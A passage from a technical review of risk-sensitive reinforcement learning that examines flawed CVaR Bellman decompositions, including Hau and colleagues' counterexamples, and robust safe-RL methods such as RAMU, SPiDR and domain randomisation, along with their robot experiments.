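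The equation for U does not contain α, which is used only to choose z, so the same solution works for every risk level. At α = 0.25, for example, the best threshold is 3, and the robot takes the safe job after earning 0.

The main drawback is the size of the new state space. The threshold is continuous, and its range grows with the rewards and the horizon. With rewards between −10 and 10 and γ = 0.99, returns can lie anywhere between −1,000 and 1,000. Many researchers considered this impractical and looked for a more compact variable.

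### Adding the risk level

Chow and colleagues, whose 2015 paper also interpreted CVaR as robustness to model errors, instead added the current risk level y to the state. They started from a theorem by Pflug and Pichler about the CVaR of a fixed policy. In the theorem, an adversary multiplies the probability of each next state s′ by a factor ξ(s′) of at most 1/y, and the CVaR from s′ onwards is taken at level y · ξ(s′). The policy's CVaR at level y is the smallest average of these later CVaRs, weighted by the altered probabilities, that the adversary can achieve.

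To find the best policy, Chow and colleagues inserted a maximum over actions at every step:

V(s, y) = max over a of { r(s, a) + γ · min over ξ of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · ξ(s′) · V(s′, y · ξ(s′)) }.

This approach was attractive because the level always lies between 0 and 1, so the same grid works whether rewards are small or large. For rewards, y · V(s, y) is a convex function of y, and with linear interpolation between grid levels the adversary's problem becomes a linear program. Each sweep of value iteration shrinks the error by a factor of γ. A single run also appeared to give the best policy for every starting state and level.

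On a map with 3,312 states, Chow and colleagues used 21 levels, and the computation took about two hours. They believed their algorithm was the first for this problem with error guarantees. Several later papers built on the equation, and one group applied it to motion planning for automated vehicles.

### A counterexample

Hau and colleagues proved in 2023 that the equation can give the wrong answer no matter how fine the grid of levels is. In their example, the risk level is 0.5 and an episode starts in one of two equally likely states. In the first, the agent can accept 0 or take a gamble that loses 50 with probability 40% and wins 100 with probability 60%. In the second, it receives 10.

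An agent that gambles gets −50 with probability 20%, 10 with probability 50% and 100 with probability 30%. The worst half of these outcomes contains all of the −50s and three-fifths of the 10s, so the true CVaR is (0.2 × (−50) + 0.3 × 10)/0.5 = −14. For an agent that accepts 0, the worst half is all zeros, so the true CVaR is 0. Choosing between the two at random cannot give a higher CVaR than the better one, so the best achievable CVaR is 0.

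In the equation, the adversary picks a new probability ζ for the first state. At level 0.5 it can double any probability, and the first state starts at 0.5, so ζ can take any value from 0 to 1. The risk level on arrival there is 0.5 × ζ/0.5 = ζ. At that level, the gamble has a CVaR of −50 if ζ is at most 0.4 and (100ζ − 60)/ζ otherwise. Weighting this by ζ and adding 10 × (1 − ζ) for the second state gives the following totals:

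| Probability ζ of the first state | Gamble | Accept 0 | Better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.4 | −14 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 22 | 2 | 22 |
| 1 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Lowest value over all ζ | −14 | 0 | 4 |

The correct procedure fixes a policy, finds the lowest value in its column, and then compares policies. The lowest values are −14 and 0, so the answer is 0. The equation instead picks the better action separately for each ζ and takes the minimum afterwards, which gives 4. In general,

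max over π of min over ζ ≤ min over ζ of max over π,

and the two sides are equal only if the problem has a saddle point, which this one lacks. The swap amounts to letting the agent choose its action after learning ζ. But ζ exists only in the adversary's calculation, and a real agent in the first state has to use one rule whatever ζ might be. Chow and colleagues made this swap in the last line of the induction behind their Bellman equation.

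Evaluating a fixed policy doesn't require moving a maximum. The minimum of each policy's column, −14 or 0, matches the direct calculation, so Pflug and Pichler's theorem remains correct. Hau and colleagues suggest that the error went unnoticed because the method works for evaluating policies.

The inequality also shows that the value from the equation can be too high but never too low, so it is an upper bound on the best CVaR. Linear interpolation between levels can only raise it further. The simulation results for Chow and colleagues' obstacle-avoiding policy still stand because they counted actual collisions, but the claim that such a policy is optimal does not.

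### Why VaR escapes and EVaR does not

VaR at level α is the highest target that the agent misses with probability at most α. Hau and colleagues show that one can compute it by dividing the permitted probability of failure among the next states, finding the best VaR in each state given its share, and taking the lowest of these values. The VaR is the highest result that any division gives. Choosing a policy and choosing a division are therefore both maximisations, so they can be done in either order. Taking the lowest value over states doesn't prevent this, because the agent can choose its action separately in each state.

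At level 0.25 in the same example, the agent can assign the whole allowance to the first state. That state occurs half the time, so the return there may be less than 10 with probability up to 50%. The gamble pays less than 10 with probability 40%, which is within the limit, and the second state always pays 10, so the VaR is 10. A direct calculation gives the same result. The method extends to any number of steps.

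Ni and Lai (2022) published a decomposition for entropic value-at-risk (EVaR) that, unlike the one for CVaR, fails even for a fixed policy. If the return is 0 or 1 with equal probability and α is 0.75, their decomposition gives 0.33, while the true EVaR is about 0.14. Hau and colleagues derive a correct formula for evaluating a policy, but using it to choose one involves the same invalid swap as for CVaR.

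### When the policy is wrong too

In the counterexample, the agent arrives in the first state at level 0.6, where the gamble and the sure 0 have equal CVaRs. If the software breaks the tie in favour of the sure 0, the policy is optimal and only the reported value is wrong. Hau and colleagues therefore give another example, with three actions in the first state, in which the policy itself is bad. The payoffs below reproduce their results. The two starting states are again equally likely, and the second now pays 200.

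| Action in the first state | Payoff | CVaR, α = 0.25 | CVaR, α = 0.5 | CVaR, α = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −600 (25%) or 600 (75%) | −200 | 0 | 133 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 67 |
| C | −100 (50%) or 400 (50%) | −100 | 50 | 100 |

At α = 0.5 the best action is C, with a CVaR of 50. Chow and colleagues' equation gives a value of 100 and a policy that takes A or B, each of which has a true CVaR of 0. The policy never selects C, because at every level A or B has a higher CVaR within the first state. C does tolerably well against any ζ, but this is no advantage if the agent can respond to each ζ separately. Larger payoffs can make the loss arbitrarily large, and similar examples exist for every α strictly between 0 and 1.

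Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, trace the failure to how the equation evaluates a policy whose actions depend on the risk level. In this example, value iteration produces the rule "take A above level 0.5 and B otherwise". The adversary in the equation leaves the starting probabilities unchanged, so the agent arrives in the first state at level 0.5 and takes B. The value is then the average of 0 and 200, or 100.

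The worst half of that policy's actual returns consists entirely of zeros from the first state. To put all the weight on those episodes, the adversary would have to raise the level in that state to 1. But at level 1 the rule prescribes A, which averages 300 there, so the change would help the agent in the equation. A real agent arrives in that state with level 0.5 and takes B, whatever the adversary does.

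Godbout and Durand call the difference between the equation's value and the true CVaR the evaluation gap, and prove for deterministic policies that it is never negative. The gap is zero exactly when one can assign a risk level to every point in every possible episode so that three conditions hold for some worst-case reweighting of episodes:

1. The level at the end of each episode equals α times the factor by which the adversary multiplies that episode's probability.
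2. At every step, the average of the next levels equals the current level.
3. At each assigned level, the policy takes the action that it actually took in the episode.

In the example, the first two conditions require a level of 1 in the first state, and the last requires a level of at most 0.5. If a policy ignores the risk level, the condition on actions holds automatically, which also explains why the method evaluates fixed policies correctly.

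Some policies that depend on the level also have no gap. The equation gives the rule "take C at level 0.5 or above and B otherwise" a value of 50, which is its true CVaR and the best possible CVaR. Value iteration doesn't select this rule because the equation incorrectly assigns another rule a value of 100.

### No single policy for every starting level

Godbout and Durand use the same example to show that a single policy optimal for every starting α, which the risk-level method was said to provide, need not exist. For starting levels of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, the best actions are B, C and A, respectively. Under each of these optimal policies, the worst-case reweighting brings the agent to the first state at level 0.5. A rule that depends only on the state and the current level would therefore have to take all three actions in that state at that level.

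The remaining threshold does separate the cases. The best starting thresholds for the three levels are 0, 200 and 600, for which the actions with the smallest expected shortfall are B, C and A, respectively.

Godbout and Durand advise practitioners to choose a risk level and then train a policy for it, instead of training one policy for all levels. They say the threshold method is also restricted to one starting level. That is true of the policy for a given threshold, but a single solution for U contains the policies for all thresholds, and so for all values of α.

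They still see practical value in a variable that always lies between 0 and 1. It is not known whether every history-dependent policy has an equivalent risk-level policy without an evaluation gap. If so, an exact algorithm for one chosen α might be possible.

### Rewards at every step

The threshold method has a technical weakness when episodes have no fixed end. The equation for U contains no reward, so information about success or failure comes only from the final shortfall. Muni and colleagues prove that the only bounded solution is then U = 0 everywhere. Value iteration that starts from zeros, the usual choice, therefore stays at zero. Bäuerle and Ott's guarantee applies only if the initial guess belongs to a special class of unbounded functions, which is hard to ensure with a neural network.

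The remedy is to track how much the agent's future rewards reduce the shortfall. Let D(s, w) be the largest expected value of w₊ − (w − G)₊, where G is the return from s onwards. Then

D(s, w) = max over a of { w₊ − (w − r)₊ + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · D(s′, (w − r)/γ) }.

The agent now receives credit as soon as a reward brings it closer to the threshold. In the depot example with z = 10, a first delivery that earns 8 gives a credit of 8. The safe job then adds 2, because only 2 of its 3 points are needed. The credits over an episode add up to the total reduction in shortfall, so the best policy does not change. D is bounded, and each sweep shrinks the error by a factor of γ from any bounded starting guess.

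A computer has to round w to a grid. Subtracting a constant from every reward can make all rewards zero or negative. Rounding w in one direction then gives a lower bound on the optimal CVaR, and rounding in the other gives an upper bound. With grid spacing Δ, each bound is within γΔ/((1 − γ)α) of the optimal CVaR. The policy from the lower-bound calculation achieves a CVaR at least as high as that bound.

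The error bound can be loose at low risk levels. For rewards between −10 and 0, γ = 0.95 and 5,000 grid points covering −200 to 200, the bound is about 1.5 at α = 1 but 15 at α = 0.1.

Muni and colleagues also derive a version of Q-learning, which learns from observed transitions without a model. The reward determines the next threshold, so one observed transition can update the estimates for every threshold on the grid. The estimates converge with probability one if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate.

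They tested both algorithms on a map where the robot loses 1 point per move and 10 for entering a crater, and sometimes moves in an unintended direction. One run per random seed covered all risk levels from 0.01 to 1. As α fell, the robot entered fewer craters and its worst returns improved. At low α, both algorithms' policies had a higher CVaR than the risk-neutral policy. The two algorithms' results agreed closely except at α between 0.5 and 0.6, where the robot switches to a longer, safer route and Q-learning was less consistent. The upper and lower bounds converged as the grid became finer. These experiments used tables of values, so they do not show how well the equation works with neural networks.

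### The CVaR of a single period

Some systems run indefinitely, and their operators care more about bad periods than about total return. *Long-Run Conditional Value at Risk Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studies the CVaR of the cost in a single period once the system reaches its long-run behaviour. In terms of rewards, this is the average reward over the worst fraction α of periods.

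Unlike static CVaR, this objective does not depend on whether bad periods cluster. A machine that fails on one random day in 20 scores the same as one that works for 19 months and then fails every day for a month. An owner who would go bankrupt after a month without income should use the CVaR of total income instead.

In exchange, the agent does not need to remember what it has earned. For a fixed threshold v, the score is the long-run average of v − (v − R)₊/α, where R is the reward in one period. Each term depends only on the current period, so the original states are sufficient. But v should be the VaR of the current policy's rewards, so it changes whenever the policy does.

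Wang and colleagues update three estimates after every period of a single continuous run. The estimate of v moves in small steps, as in quantile regression. A Q function estimates the value of each action given v. The policy shifts towards the action with the best Q value, but more slowly than the estimate of v, so that the estimate can adjust as the policy changes.

Wang and colleagues prove that the estimates of v and Q track their moving targets, even if the agent tries some actions less and less often. Their result for the policy is weaker, since it converges to a local optimum only under two conditions. The policy must come close enough to a local optimum late enough in training, and the best action in each state must be strictly better than the others. Rojas and Lee's 2025 method, RED, is guaranteed to reach the optimal CVaR if the agent updates all state-action pairs at balanced rates.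 In experiments on machine replacement and energy storage, Wang and colleagues' method came closer to the optimal CVaR on average than RED and changed its preferred actions less often.

### Checking CVaR value-iteration code

Much of the published code predates the counterexample or builds on work that does. The following checks take little time.

1. Find out which variable the code adds to the state. A remaining threshold or a running total of rewards is sound. If the variable is a risk level and the code maximises over actions inside the adversary's minimisation, its values are only upper bounds.
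2. Run both of Hau and colleagues' examples without discounting. A correct program returns 0 for the two-action example and 50 for the three-action example at α = 0.5, while a program with the invalid swap returns 4 and 100. The three-action example also tests the policy, which should take C. If the code requires a single starting state, add one that leads to the two original states with equal probability.
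3. Simulate the policy, including its updates of the extra variable, and estimate the static CVaR of the returns. If the code uses risk levels and its converged value matches the simulation, the policy is close to optimal, because that value is an upper bound on every policy's CVaR. A value well above the simulated one may come from the invalid swap, a coarse grid or sampling error.
4. Check the conventions. Setting α = 1 should give the mean and a very small α should give the worst outcome. For VaR, a fair coin worth 0 or 1 has both 0 and 1 as valid quantiles at level 0.5, and Hau and colleagues found a published algorithm that claimed to compute the lower one but computed the upper one.
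5. In code that uses thresholds, make sure that the grid covers every possible return and that the search for the best starting threshold covers the whole grid. Then halve the spacing and see whether the answer changes. If the values are all zero in a problem without a fixed end, the program has probably found the useless bounded solution.

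## Training on a distortion measure over transition models

Engineers who train robots in simulation rarely know exactly how the real robot will behave, but they can often say which transition models are plausible. In domain randomisation, the simulator uses this knowledge to draw new physical settings at the start of each episode, and the agent maximises its average return over all of them. For a humanoid robot, *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) lists contact friction from 0.2 to 1.1, link masses from 70% to 130% of their nominal values, and command delays from 20 to 60 milliseconds. Domain randomisation is an example of static model risk with the mean as the risk measure.

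A policy that is safe on average over simulators can be unsafe in one of them. Many robot tasks have a separate safety cost, such as the number of steps with a joint beyond its limit, and a budget for the average cost. Suppose a policy has a cost of 20 in one simulator and 160 in another, both equally likely, and the budget is 100. The average is 90, so the policy passes, but a real robot that behaves like the second simulator will exceed the budget. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the real cost can also exceed the simulated average because no simulator is a perfect copy of the world.

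*EPOpt* (Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues, 2016) moved the emphasis to simulators where the policy does poorly. The method draws a simulator for each episode, runs the policy in it, and updates the policy using only the episodes with the lowest returns. The objective is therefore the static CVaR of returns from episodes simulated in many models.

Both methods need a simulator with adjustable settings, but Queeney and Benosman's method, risk-averse model uncertainty (RAMU), can also learn from a single real environment. Its objective is nested model risk.

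### From one observed step to a target

The agent trains two critics, Q_r for future reward and Q_c for future cost. Each round of training goes as follows.

1. Run the current policy in the training environment and store every transition, which consists of the state s, action a, reward r, cost c and next state s′.
2. Take a batch of stored transitions. For each one, draw n random vectors x₁, …, xₙ, with every coordinate uniform between −2ε and 2ε, and compute the perturbed next states s̃ᵢ = s + (s′ − s)(1 + xᵢ), coordinate by coordinate.
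3. Let the policy choose an action aᵢ in each perturbed state, and compute the reward target r + γQ_r(s̃ᵢ, aᵢ) and the cost target c + γQ_c(s̃ᵢ, aᵢ).
4. Sort the reward targets from lowest to highest and the cost targets from highest to lowest. Multiply the i-th target in each list by g(i/n) − g((i − 1)/n) and add up the results.
5. Adjust each critic to reduce its squared distance from its weighted target, then update the policy.

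Each x stands for a transition model in which every state change is somewhat larger or smaller than in training. With ε = 0.10, the changes range from 80% to 120% of their observed size and deviate from it by 10% on average.

For example, suppose a running robot accelerates from 2 to 3 metres per second in one step, earns 1 point and incurs no cost. Higher speed brings more reward but also strains the joints. With n = 5 and the Wang transform at η = 0.75, one update might use these figures:

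| Perturbation x | Next speed (m/s) | Q_r | Weight for reward | Q_c | Weight for cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −15% | 2.85 | 50 | 0.46 | 3 | 0.06 |
| −5% | 2.95 | 55 | 0.23 | 4 | 0.10 |
| +2% | 3.02 | 58 | 0.15 | 5 | 0.15 |
| +10% | 3.10 | 60 | 0.10 | 8 | 0.23 |
| +18% | 3.18 | 62 | 0.06 | 14 | 0.46 |

The weighted average of Q_r is about 54.0, so at γ = 0.99 the reward target is 1 + 0.99 × 54.0 = 54.5. Equal weights would give 57.4. The cost target is 9.5, compared with 6.7 for equal weights. The reward target gives more weight to models in which the robot accelerates too little, and the cost target to models in which it accelerates too much, so the algorithm sorts the two lists separately.

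The policy update is the same as in ordinary safe reinforcement learning. Queeney and Benosman used a rule that raises the reward when the estimated cost is within the budget and lowers the cost when it is not.

### Why the critics converge

For a fixed policy, the update with exact risk measures is a contraction, so it brings any two critics closer together. Suppose the critics differ by at most D at every state and action. Their Bellman targets then differ by at most γD under each transition model, so adding γD to either critic's targets makes them at least as high as the other's. This raises their risk measure by exactly γD, by translation invariance, and makes it at least as high as the other critic's, by monotonicity. The updated critics therefore differ by at most γD, even if the models rank in a different order for each critic.

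Repeated updates converge to the same critic from any starting point, as in ordinary value iteration. At γ = 0.99, however, reducing the error tenfold can take about 230 sweeps. Queeney and Benosman prove the result through the equivalent distributionally robust problem. Their proof does not cover errors from neural networks or from a policy that changes during training.

### Results on five control tasks

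The experiments used five simulated tasks from the Real-World RL Suite: swinging up a pole on a cart, and making a two-legged and a four-legged robot each walk and run. Each episode lasted 1,000 steps and had a cost budget of 100. Each step could add at most one point of reward and one unit of cost. Queeney and Benosman trained five policies per task, each for one million steps, with ε = 0.10, n = 5 and the Wang transform at η = 0.75.

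They then changed one physical quantity at a time. The pole's length ranged from 75% to 125% of its training value, the two-legged robot's torso length from a third to five thirds, and the four-legged robot's torso density from 50% to 150%. In the results below, "safe" is the share of policies within the cost budget across all tasks and test environments. Reward and cost are scaled so that ordinary safe training has a value of 1 for each.

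| Training method | Safe | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safe training | 51% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| RAMU, Wang transform | 80% | 1.08 | 0.51 |
| RAMU, plain average over models | 74% | 1.05 | 0.67 |
| Domain randomisation, tested quantity | 76% | 1.14 | 0.72 |
| Domain randomisation, different quantity | 55% | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| Adversarial training | 82% | 1.05 | 0.48 |

The plain average raised the safe share by 23 percentage points, and the Wang weights added another 6, so most of the improvement came from perturbing the next states rather than from risk aversion. One likely reason is that averaging over nearby states spreads the high cost just beyond a safety limit to the states just inside it, so the agent keeps some distance even without extra weight on bad outcomes. Risk aversion had a larger effect on the cost itself, which fell from 0.67 to 0.51.

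Domain randomisation earned the most reward when it varied the same quantity that changed in the tests. Its training range was the middle half of the test range. When it varied the pole's mass or the ground's friction instead, it did little better than ordinary training. RAMU used no information about which quantity would change, yet it was at least as safe as both versions of domain randomisation in four of the five tasks.

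Adversarial training, which used the action-robust method, was safer on the two four-legged tasks, and RAMU was safer on the other three. The overall difference of two points is too small to rank them. Each task makes up a fifth of the total, so a change of 30 points on a single task shifts the total by 6 points, as much as the difference between the Wang transform and the plain average. The test environments also add little independent evidence, because the same 25 policies per method were tested in all of them.

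The large improvement over ordinary safe training is more convincing, but the experiments cover only three robot bodies, with one kind of physical change for each. They do not test delayed commands, faulty sensors, several changes at once or real hardware. A policy could also violate the limit on up to 10% of its steps and still count as safe.

### Choosing the distribution over models

RAMU works with any distribution from which the designer can draw models and next states. Random percentages are convenient because they mean the same in any unit and require no knowledge of the robot. But they leave out several kinds of change:

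- If a coordinate did not change during the observed step, its perturbed value does not change either. A robot that stands still in training never meets a gust of wind in its targets.
- At ε = 0.10, no perturbed change is more than 20% larger than the observed one or in the opposite direction. If commands arrive late, a robot may still be accelerating when it should be braking.
- The coordinates vary independently, so a perturbed state can combine a position and a velocity that no real motion would produce.

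A more cautious risk measure cannot make up for these omissions.

The formal problem also draws a new model at every step, whereas a change such as a longer torso lasts for the whole episode. A policy therefore gains nothing in this problem by detecting the change and adapting to it, as is true of any nested model risk. As and colleagues note that under domain randomisation, too, the best policy may need to depend on the history, but they train policies that depend only on the current state, as Queeney and Benosman do.

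Queeney and Benosman compared values of ε from 0.05 to 0.20 on the two running tasks and chose 0.10 as a compromise, because larger values made the policies safer but reduced their reward. They made this comparison in the changed test environments, so the main results on those two tasks may look slightly better than they should. A designer with a few recorded movements of the real system could instead divide each real change of state by the change the simulator predicted, then choose ε so that most of the ratios lie between 1 − 2ε and 1 + 2ε. If many of the ratios are negative, the designer needs a different kind of perturbation to represent the errors.

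A third option, besides physical ranges and generic percentages, is a Bayesian distribution that the agent updates as data arrive. *Robust Bayesian Dynamic Programming for On-policy Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested this approach on a coin-toss game and an inventory problem, where transition probabilities differed between training and deployment. Applying CVaR to the model uncertainty led to lower deployment costs than applying the mean. In the coin-toss game, a distributionally robust method with a fixed uncertainty set did better only when the actual change matched the set's size.

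### Averaging the risk

The algorithm's targets differ from the objective in the theory. The objective averages the value of the next state under each model, then takes the risk of those averages. But each stored transition contains only one next state, and all n perturbed states are versions of it, so the algorithm computes the risk for that one next state. A critic trained with squared error learns the average of its targets, which here is the average of these risks.

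Let V be the value of a state and f_x(s, s′) the perturbed next state. With rewards, and ignoring the policy's random choice of action for now, the two quantities are

intended: ρ over x of E_{s′}[ V(f_x(s, s′)) ],

learned: E_{s′}[ ρ over x of V(f_x(s, s′)) ].

A coherent risk measure of rewards is concave. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a concave function is never higher than the function of the average, so the learned value is at most the intended one. For costs, the inequality reverses, so the learned cost is at least the intended cost. The critic is at least as pessimistic as intended in both cases.

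The difference can be large. In one example, a drone drifts left or right with equal probability, and two models are equally likely. The drone drifts 80% of the observed distance in one model and 120% in the other.

| Model | Value after drifting left | Value after drifting right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short drift | 4 | 10 | 7 |
| Long drift | 10 | 4 | 7 |

Both models average 7, so the intended value is 7 under any coherent distortion measure, whichever model is true. The learned value under CVaR at level 0.5 is only 4, because each observed drift makes a different model look bad and the critic treats chance within a model as if it were uncertainty about the model.

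The gap between the learned and intended values disappears if the training environment is deterministic, as many physics simulators are, because each state and action then has only one next state. Random actions create a similar gap, since the algorithm draws a single action in each perturbed state and an unlucky draw can make a model look worse than it is. Averaging over several actions would reduce that gap with little extra computation. Reducing the first gap requires sampling several next states from the same state and action, as estimating nested return risk does.

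Using only five perturbations has the opposite effect, because a small sample often misses the worst models. If the value rises linearly with x, the exact Wang score at η = 0.75 is below the mean by 20% of the difference between the highest and lowest values, but the five-sample target is below it by only 16% of that difference on average. The critic in this example is therefore less cautious than the formal objective when the environment and policy are deterministic. Queeney and Benosman reported no meaningful improvement from larger samples.

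### Tests by other groups

Three other groups have since tested RAMU, either alongside their own methods or as part of a benchmark. One group, As and colleagues, compared it with SPiDR, which adds a safety penalty to domain randomisation. At every step, SPiDR predicts the next state with several simulators that have different settings. It sums the variances of the predictions over all coordinates, multiplies the total by a constant λ, and adds the result to the safety cost. This leads the policy to avoid situations in which the simulators' predictions differ.

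The penalty comes from an upper bound on the real cost, which is the average simulated cost plus a term that grows with the distance between simulated and real dynamics. That distance is unknown, so SPiDR uses the disagreement between simulators instead. A policy whose penalised cost stays within the budget is safe in reality if the penalty is at least as large as the unknown term. But simulators that all omit the same effect, such as a delay, can produce similar predictions that are all wrong. The penalty also applies when every predicted state is harmless, whereas RAMU's targets change only if the perturbed states have different values.

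RAMU and SPiDR performed about equally well on the Real-World RL Suite. In a simulated race-car task, where the training simulator left out effects that occurred in the test environment, only SPiDR stayed within the safety limit. For a test on a real four-legged robot, the Unitree Go1, As and colleagues trained policies entirely in simulation. RAMU's policies followed commands in 12% of trials (± 4.8 points) and fell in the others, while SPiDR's completed every trial. RAMU ran with its default settings, so the test shows that those settings do not carry over to this robot, but other distributions over models might work. Domain randomisation violated the safety limits on both the real race car and the Go1, even when it satisfied them in simulation.

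Chen and colleagues, who share an author with the SPiDR paper, adapted RAMU to another training algorithm, PPO, and kept the original values of ε, n and η. They tested it on a simulated humanoid with delayed commands and on a robot arm that opens a drawer. RAMU trained only in the nominal environment, whereas SPiDR and domain randomisation trained across ranges of settings. Chen and colleagues concluded that only the two methods with safety constraints, especially SPiDR, combined good performance with safety on both tasks. In the drawer task, SPiDR succeeded in 99.6% of episodes and kept 84% within the cost budget. Domain randomisation opened the drawer as reliably but kept no episode within the budget. That version had no safety constraint, so the result is little evidence about constrained domain randomisation.

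In *Fuz-RL*, Wan, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested RAMU on four other tasks, in which a cart with a pole or a small quadrotor has to hold still or follow a path. They disturbed the observations, the actions or the physics. They combined their own method with three safe training algorithms, which gave 36 comparisons with RAMU. Their method had a higher return in 83.3% of these and, by their count, a lower rate of safety violations in 52.8%, though the second figure includes three ties. The results below are counted from their published averages, which they round to two decimal places.

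| Disturbance | Fuz-RL: higher return | Fuz-RL: fewer violations | RAMU: fewer violations | Tied on violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observations | 8 of 12 | 5 | 7 | 0 |
| Actions | 12 of 12 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Physics | 10 of 12 | 4 | 7 | 1 |
| Total | 30 of 36 | 16 | 17 | 3 |

The methods are therefore about equally safe. RAMU did better when the physics changed, which is the kind of change it targets, but it usually earned less reward. Many of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs.

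Fuz-RL also perturbs the next state and combines sorted values, but a neural network learns the weights. It uses a "fuzzy measure", in which the weight of a group of perturbations can differ from the sum of its members' weights. A parameter λ (unrelated to SPiDR's) controls the difference, and at λ = 0 the weights are ordinary probabilities. Wan and colleagues determine λ from the individual weights g₁, …, g_K by solving

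(1 + λg₁)(1 + λg₂)⋯(1 + λg_K) = 1 + λ.

In Fuz-RL's implementation, the network's last layer makes the individual weights add up to one. The left-hand side then exceeds the right for every λ above −1 except zero, so λ must be zero. Sorting therefore makes no difference, apart from a tiny effect of the limits on each weight, and the target is a learned weighted average rather than a worst case. If the code matches this description, Fuz-RL's results are further evidence that averaging over perturbed states improves robustness even without risk aversion.
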